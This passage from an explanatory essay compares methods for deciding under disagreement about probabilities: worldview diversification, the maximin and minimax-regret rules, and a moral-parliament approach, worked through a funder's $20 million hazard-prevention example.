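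In Sandberg's model, exactly one of several scenarios will happen, and the payoff is the square root of the effort spent on it. He gave each scenario a share of effort proportional to its probability raised to some power, and tried different powers, where zero gives equal shares and 1 gives shares proportional to probability. To his surprise, concentrating effort on the more likely scenarios worked best. With two scenarios, equal shares gave a payoff of 0.71 and the best allocation gave about 0.8. The best power was about 2, as the square-root row of the table would suggest.

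Sandberg then noticed he had assumed that people know the true probabilities. When he replaced their estimates with random guesses, equal shares did best. When the estimates were half guesswork and half truth, the best power was still about 2. People should therefore follow their weights if the weights contain a fair amount of information, and spread their effort evenly if they don't. With weights of one third and two thirds and square-root returns, an even split loses only about 5% of the possible value.

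He also let people spend some of their effort on improving the probabilities first. This helped much less than he had expected, because spreading effort already gave most of the benefit that could come from better probabilities. Better information is worth more in the running example (up to $12 million with equal weights), because the decision-maker must either pay for the whole programme or refuse, and so can't spread the money.

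### Worldview diversification in practice

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has divided its money between worldviews for about a decade. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky explained the reasons in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). He guessed that in causes like farm animal welfare and risks from advanced AI, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good.

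He imagined ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the others. If one share of the budget does one unit of good on an ordinary worldview, spreading the money evenly produces 5 + 9, or 14 units. Putting all ten shares on the best worldview produces only 2 × 5, or 10 units, because ten times the money does only twice as much good. If the same rate of diminishing returns applies throughout, the best split gives about 53% of the money to the best worldview and 5% to each of the others, which produces about 15.7 units. If one worldview were more than nine times as good as each of the others, putting all the money on it would do more good than an even split.

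This argument fails if the worldviews' expected values differ enormously, and Karnofsky's own example shows how easily they can. He used an estimate that preventing the loss of one year of human life from malaria costs about $100. Campaigns against cages had spared over 200 hens per dollar, and he assumed that each hen's life was 25% better for two years. That is equivalent to providing a year of hen life for one cent. Someone who values a year of hen life as much as a year of human life should conclude that the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar, while someone who thinks hens don't matter should conclude that they do none. Even a 1% chance that the first person is right would make the campaigns 100 times as good in expectation, and diminishing returns would fall far short of closing that gap.

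Karnofsky gave another argument for people whose values differ. If they had to agree on how to share resources before knowing who would be rich, they might agree that whoever got most of the money should put some into everyone else's favourite causes. With returns like those he assumed, a rich person who gave nine tenths of their money to other causes would lose only half of what they could have achieved for their own, and the other causes would gain far more. The argument doesn't require anyone to compare the value of a hen's life with a person's, but it depends on people keeping an agreement they never actually made.

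Coefficient Giving's current description of its approach, *Worldview Diversification*, lists four worldviews, which respectively favour measurable gains in health and income, the prevention of global catastrophes, scientific and technological progress, and the welfare of animals as well as people. The foundation divides money mainly according to how credible it finds each worldview overall, without a precise formula. It accepts that it won't maximise its impact by any single standard. It recommends the approach mainly for large budgets, and thinks that small donors, or those with more conviction, can sensibly concentrate on one area.

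Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Its spending on technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million, because its staff had come to think that progress depended mainly on money and talent. This makes Ngo's 2022 reply to Shah much weaker. Ngo argued that doubling a worldview's share of the money wouldn't change much in AI alignment, since nobody knew how to use more funding. Coefficient Giving hasn't abandoned its other worldviews for AI, since it is also expanding its giving to global health in 2026 and 2027 and has committed $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations.

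The letter describes a somewhat different method from the explainer's. It says the foundation has tried to equalise the good done by the last dollar within causes and "sometimes across" them. Doing that across worldviews requires comparing the good done by the last dollar spent on hens with that done by the last dollar spent on AI safety, and the explainer says there may be no common scale for such comparisons. In practice, the foundation seems to use expected value where it trusts the comparison and credibility where it doesn't. Larger budgets ease the conflict, but the letter says the foundation still faces some "zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds".

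### Rules for a whole range of probabilities

A funder who doesn't trust any set of weights can also keep every expert's probability and choose by a rule that needs no weights. *Policymaking under scientific uncertainty* (Roussos, 2020) discusses several such rules. The best-known cautious one is the worst-case rule, or maximin expected utility. The funder works out each option's expected value under each expert's probability, then chooses the option whose lowest value is highest.

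The minimax-regret rule instead uses regret, which is how far an option's expected value falls below that of the best available option under a given probability. You find each option's largest regret across the probabilities you are considering, then choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| | Value if the funder's 2% is right | Value if the experts' 0.02% is right | Worst value | Largest regret |
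|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | +$180 million | −$18 million | −$18 million | $18 million |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | $180 million |

Under the worst-case rule, the funder would refuse, because paying could have an expected loss of $18 million. The funder would pay under the minimax-regret rule, because refusing could mean missing an expected gain of $180 million.

The worst-case rule matches how people often behave when they lack evidence. Suppose one urn contains equal numbers of red and black balls, and another contains red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to pick. No single probability for the second urn can justify this, because red and black can't both have less than a 50% chance. Someone who judges each bet by its worst possible proportion will prefer the first urn both times.

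But Roussos thinks the rule is wildly over-cautious if the set includes every probability that the evidence allows. The second urn might contain almost no red balls, so the rule would favour a tiny prize for a bet on the first urn over an enormous prize for a bet on red from the second. In the running example, one expert's estimate of 0.02% would be enough to block the programme even if 99 other experts agreed with the funder.

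The worst-case rule's result can also depend on whether the funder counts the damage from the hazard. The table counts only what the programme adds. Suppose the funder counts the damage too and consults only Expert B. Without the programme, the expected loss is $1 billion on the funder's figures and $10 million on Expert B's. With it, the expected losses are $820 million and $28 million, including the cost. The worst case is now better with the programme, so the rule favours paying. If Expert A joins the panel, the rule favours refusing again, because A's figures give the worst case for both options. On those figures, the expected loss is $2 billion without the programme and $2.018 billion with it. Counting the damage is closer to the rule's definition, and it makes the decision depend entirely on the expert who thinks the hazard is most likely.

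The minimax-regret rule doesn't have this problem, since adding the same damage to both options leaves the difference between them unchanged. But it isn't as free of weights as it looks. Let V be the value of averting the loss, C the cost, and p₁ and p₂ the highest and lowest probabilities in the set, one above break-even and the other below. The largest regret from refusing is Vp₁ − C, and the largest regret from paying is C − Vp₂. Paying has the smaller one when

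V(p₁ + p₂) ÷ 2 > C.

For a yes-or-no choice, the rule therefore gives the same answer as a linear average with half the weight on the highest estimate and half on the lowest. In the running example, that average is 1.01%, about five times the break-even probability. Adding 1,000 experts who said 0.02% would not change it. A single estimate above 0.38% would be enough to justify the programme, however poor the reasoning behind it, so the rule is even more sensitive to one high estimate than an equally weighted average of all the estimates.

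Adding an option the funder would never choose can also change the answer. Suppose someone offers the funder an investment with an expected gain of $200 million if the experts are right and an expected loss of $150 million if the funder is right.

| | Regret if the funder is right | Regret if the experts are right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for the programme | 0 | $218 million | $218 million |
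| Refuse both | $180 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| Make the investment | $330 million | 0 | $330 million |

Under this rule, the funder should now refuse both the programme and the investment, although the same rule recommended the programme before the investment was offered. Adding an option doesn't cause this kind of reversal under the worst-case rule.

Other rules require an option that does well enough under every probability in the set. Roussos notes that often no option does. Paying does badly at 0.02% and refusing does badly at 2%, so the funder would have to narrow the range first. People usually do this by taking a best estimate and varying it a little. If the funder allows for a factor of five either way, the decision depends on the starting estimate, because paying is better throughout the range around 2% and refusing is better throughout the range around 0.02%.

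Roussos favours also tracking how confident people are in each range. Someone who draws ten balls from the second urn and gets three red ones has learned little about the proportions, while someone who draws 100 and gets 45 red ones can be more confident that the share is close to half. The funder might be almost certain that the chance of averting the loss is between 0.02% and 2%, but only fairly confident that it is above 0.2%. People can reasonably demand more confidence before making a choice that would lose more money if it were wrong. Here, wrongly paying loses $18 million and wrongly refusing loses $180 million, so the funder should need less confidence to pay than to refuse.

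### One programme, yes or no

Ngo's approach works least well for choices like the funder's. If turning left is vital on one worldview and turning right is vital on another, any decision will look terrible on one of them. Ngo replies that real decisions seldom have only two options, and people can usually find a compromise. The $20 million programme is an exception, because spending a third of the money wouldn't provide a third of the protection.

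With equal weights on the three estimates, a parliament would hold a lottery with a one-in-three chance of paying. Under the linear average, paying is worth $48 million and refusing is worth nothing, so the lottery is worth $16 million. By that standard, no lottery can beat choosing the better option. The lottery is fair to the delegates, but they stand for probability estimates, which the funder isn't trying to treat fairly.

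Dividing a larger budget among worldviews can help. If the funder has $100 million and the funder's own worldview controls a third of it, that worldview's delegate can buy the whole programme and have $13 million left. The delegate needs a weight of at least 20% to do this. With a total budget of $1 billion, 2% would be enough, and with only $20 million, the delegate would need all the weight. This is a strange way to decide whether the programme is worth buying, because the size of the budget is not evidence about the hazard or the programme. Expected value requires a weight of 9.1% whatever the budget.

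Delegates could also trade across several decisions. Experts A and B think paying would waste $18 million, while according to the funder's model, refusing would forgo ten times that much. The experts' delegates might let the programme go ahead in return for control over some later grant. Ngo suggests imagining that the delegates strike such deals before they know which decisions will come up or who will make them, although he admits nobody has worked out the details. If this is the funder's only decision, there may be nothing to offer in return.

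The remaining possibility is to let the delegates with the most at stake decide. On the funder's figures, paying gains $180 million, which at one-third weight is $60 million. On the experts' figures, paying loses $18 million, which at two-thirds weight is $12 million. Paying therefore comes out ahead by $48 million, the same answer as the linear average. If the worldviews measure value in the same dollars, the policy approach reduces to expected value. If they don't, the funder can't tell which delegate has more at stake.
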